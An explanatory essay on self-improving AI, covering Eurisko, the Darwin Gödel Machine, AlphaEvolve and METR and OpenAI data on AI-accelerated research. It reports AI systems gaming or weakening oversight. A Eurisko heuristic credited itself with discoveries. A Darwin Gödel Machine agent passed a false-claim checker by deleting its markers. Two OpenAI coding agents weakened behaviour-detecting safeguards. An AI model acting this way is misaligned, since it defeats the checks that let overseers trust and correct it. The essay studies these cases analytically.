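Eurisko also had the problem that Minsky later worried about in *The Self*, where a way of thinking gives itself the credit for a success. One of the first heuristics Eurisko invented soon had nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because heuristics could alter any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added, Lenat finally put a small amount of code where no heuristic could change it.

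Neither program kept improving for long. Ken Haase, who wrote a successor called Cyrano, looked back on both programs in *Discovery Systems* (1987). He observed that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines within reach, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success because its behaviour was new and interesting, but a failure of method because nobody did follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. The explanation based on Lisp is therefore plausible but mostly untested. Someone could have tested it more directly by running AM with the same concepts in several languages and counting how many edits were useful in each.

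### An agent that edits its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the new version will do better. Such a machine would never make a harmful change, as long as its definition of "better" was right. But the proofs are practically impossible to find for realistic programs.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests. The system started with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code around it, which included the model's instructions, its tools and the order in which it worked. The agent could rewrite all of this code, but not the model, the tests or the program that chose which agent to modify next. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

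In each round, the system chooses an agent. The agent examines records of its own attempts at the test tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent first attempts 10 tasks, to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt another 140. Every agent that can still edit code goes into an archive, even if it scores badly. When choosing an agent, the system favours those with high scores and few descendants, but it can choose any agent in the archive.

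After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. The first agent had solved 20.0%. Among other changes, the agents had learned to view particular lines instead of whole files, and to try several solutions and choose the best.

Only 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code. The other 39 either didn't run or had lost that ability. A competent model had planned every change using records of its own mistakes. Some agents that could still edit code may have become worse in other ways, so the share of harmful changes was probably higher than 39 in 80. But each failure wasted only one round, because the agent had changed a copy of itself and the original still worked.

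Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system without some of its features. This table includes their results on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, where the first agent scored 14.0%:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given |
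| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

Without the archive, nearly all the improvement disappeared. If a change made the agent worse without crippling it, every later change had to build on the worse agent. Modifying only the best agent worked better, but still scored about 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench. This strategy is a simple form of Minsky's Investment Principle, since it keeps developing whatever works best now. In the full system, two of the final agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

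Letting improved agents make the later changes also raised the final SWE-bench score by 11 points and the share of new agents that could still edit code by 19 points. Improvement made the system better at changing itself, although The Optimization Paradox predicts that changes become more dangerous as a system improves. However, most of this evidence comes from single runs. The researchers ran the full system on Polyglot three times and got an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full system solved only five more of the 50 Polyglot tasks than the version without self-improvement.

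Text is the interface between the fixed model and the changeable code. To test this interface, the researchers took the code that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran it with two other models. On SWE-bench, replacing the original code with the evolved code raised the score from 23.0% to 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini and from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The second result also shows how much the code and the model still depended on each other. Replacing Claude 3.5 with the newer model didn't help with the original code, but it added almost 10 points with the evolved code. The interface ensured that the code would run with a different model, but the gains didn't always carry over. Code that had evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised Claude 3.5's score there only from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7's from 35.6% to 36.8%.

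In a side experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used. A checking program relied on special markers in the agent's records to detect false claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. The checker itself was out of the agent's reach, but it depended on markers the agent could change, so protecting the checker fully would have meant protecting the markers too.

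### Moving the fixed boundary

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several later systems that make more of the agent changeable or use different rules for choosing what to modify. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task, instead of between rounds. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. This makes sense if an agent's own score is a poor guide to how much its descendants can improve. Biologists make the same distinction between fitness and evolvability.

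The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it chose parents or kept its archive. Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains in several areas. A fixed procedure limits what a system can discover, but the system can't damage it. If a system damages an editable procedure, the damage affects every later change, so the system needs an undamaged copy to return to. Lenat needed a fixed part even in Eurisko, where the protected code was very small.

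### Evolving marked blocks of code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve mostly improves programs other than itself. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, an engineer marks in advance the only blocks of a program that AlphaEvolve may rewrite. The engineer also writes a function that scores each new version. The form of the scoring function's inputs and outputs stays the same, so AlphaEvolve can replace a block with something completely different as long as the rest of the program can still use it.

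Two language models propose the changes. They receive several earlier programs with their scores and write edits to one of them. In the original system, the faster model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced many ideas, while the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. New versions go through easy tests first, and only those that do well move on to harder ones, which can take about 100 hours of computing time. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores return to the database. To avoid ending up with only variations on one design, AlphaEvolve also tries to keep programs that differ in features such as length.

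AlphaEvolve shows how much informed proposals can help. DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, used small language models to evolve single functions of up to 20 lines, and needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve evolves up to hundreds of lines of code with thousands of proposals. Better models are only part of the reason, because AlphaEvolve also gives them more information and tests each program for longer. But Novikov and colleagues found that its results improved with better models, and got worse when they gave the models only the original program each time instead of earlier successes.

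AlphaEvolve was tested on over 50 mathematical problems, matching the best known solution on about 75% of them and beating it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method used since 1969. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that other researchers have since used it to establish new limits on how well fast algorithms can approximate the best solutions to some hard problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem. The approach doesn't depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that can use freely downloadable models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

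AlphaEvolve contributed to its own improvement. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had made one important operation in the training of Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. The operation must therefore have taken up about 5% of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have shortened training by only about 5%. The narrow boundary made the change safe, because engineers could check that the new version gave the same results as the old one, but it also limited how much the change could achieve.

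People still had to decide what counted as an improvement. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. The scoring function stayed fixed during each run, but people kept revising it between runs. Like AlphaEvolve, Simon's burglar relied on feedback that someone else had provided, in his case the clicks of the defective safe.

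All these systems combine changeable parts with fixed ones, and they improved much more than Minsky's argument might lead us to expect. But none of the experiments compared a modular agent with a tangled one, so their evidence for modularity is indirect. They do provide good evidence for keeping old versions and using a capable model to propose changes.

### Models that help to build their successors

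AI companies now use a looser form of self-improvement on a much larger scale. Their models write code, run experiments and monitor training for the next models, while people choose most of the goals and decide which results to keep. Any part of the next model can change, including its weights, so the process has fewer fixed parts than AlphaEvolve.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours.

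Progress was weaker on work that requires judgement. METR also asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Checking whether a research direction is worth pursuing is much harder than checking whether a program runs, which a computer can do. Self-improving systems need a reliable test, so they may improve more slowly on this kind of work.

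OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own agents complete research tasks without human help:

| Tasks that agents received | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work, March 2026 | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work, October 2026 | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work, March 2026 | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work, October 2026 | 35% |
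| Monitoring training runs for problems, August to October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users, August to October 2026 | 25% |

The gap between the last two rows is what we might expect if interactions make work harder. An agent that monitors a training run mostly reads information and needn't change anything. Code that runs a model for users has to fit the model, the chips, the available memory and strict limits on delay. But the two jobs differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from their success rates how much of the gap comes from interactions. METR's and OpenAI's figures measure the pace of progress, but neither organisation tested how modularity affects it.

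The rise between March and October may also overstate how much the agents improved, because the researchers may have started giving them different tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports this caution from OpenAI. The researchers still seem to value the agents. In a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents.

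*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a separate METR study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of this acceleration, and it saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

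Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. For example, a faster pace might come partly from better training methods that people had invented, or from more computing power.

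Agents that work on their own successors can also change things that their developers meant to protect. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards designed to detect problematic AI behaviour. Lenat could solve a similar problem by protecting a small piece of Eurisko's code. OpenAI's task is harder because an agent may legitimately need access to much of the same software.

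### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that progress in AI would encounter a *complexity brake*, in which the better scientists understand intelligence, the harder it becomes for them to learn more. Minsky reached a similar conclusion, but he worried about changes that damage a working machine, while Allen thought each advance in understanding would require more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories.

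Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, applied the idea to current AI in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on his site Interconnects. He quotes a passage that supports Allen's argument with the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts are weak evidence because they give a transistor the same weight as an improved mousetrap. Lambert's own argument is stronger. He expects models to become central to AI research, but thinks friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

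One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single measure, while good researchers have to make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. This difficulty combines the Optimization Paradox with the interaction problem. He also expects people to keep deciding how a company allocates its computing power, because the experiments are expensive.

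Lambert's other objection is that adding more agents helps less and less. He illustrates this with *Amdahl's law*, a formula from computer engineering. If a share *p* of a job can be divided among *N* workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job gets done

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

times as fast as with one worker. With *p* = 90%, ten agents are about 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 agents are 9.2 times as fast, and even a million can't quite reach 10 times. A modular design could raise this limit by letting agents do more of the work separately. If it increased *p* to 99%, the limit would be 100 times. But somebody would still have to find useful work for all the agents, and Lambert doubts that many people could think of 300 tasks a day.

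Thomas Kwa of METR makes a similar point about programming. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, and they need both in fixed proportions. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, they could at most double their output. The limit would rise if AI also sped up the other work. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

The main reply is that self-improvement needn't rely on random changes. It slows most in a system that makes random changes, tests them slowly and can't undo its mistakes. AlphaEvolve needed far fewer proposals than FunSearch, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving although nearly half its changes were failures. Better models should also propose better changes and write better tests, which would make harmful changes easier to avoid or reject even as helpful ones became harder to find.

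METR's estimate supports this reply, because Lambert didn't predict that the pace would double. But it doesn't settle the question, because Lambert expected large gains as companies automated the easier parts of their work, and warned that the beginning of an S-shaped curve looks exponential.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three stages: better models do more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the evidence for the first stage has become much stronger. At the second stage, AI had already doubled the pace without being limited by a shortage of computing power, which counts against the strictest versions of this limit. A shortage could still appear later, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

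In McNerney's model, each halving of the cost takes 16 times as many attempts as the last for the modular twelve-part product, and 4,096 times as many for the fully linked one. Suppose the product helps to carry out the research, and each halving of its cost lets researchers make attempts 20 times as fast. The modular product then reaches each halving in 16/20, or 80%, of the time the last one took, so its improvement accelerates. The fully linked product takes about 200 times as long for each halving as for the last, so its improvement practically stops. These numbers are invented, and the model's attempts are blind, but the example shows that the same feedback could accelerate progress in a modular system but not in a fully linked one.

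The figure of 20 also depends on researchers being able to test each attempt with little compute. This is realistic for a coding agent, which can try a change on a few dozen tasks and discard it. Testing a new way to train a large model is harder, because a full training run takes far too much compute to repeat for every idea. Researchers test most ideas on small models first, but Davidson notes that some methods may work only at a large scale. Researchers could then reject a good idea because it failed on a small model, or approve one whose side effects appear only in the full-sized model.
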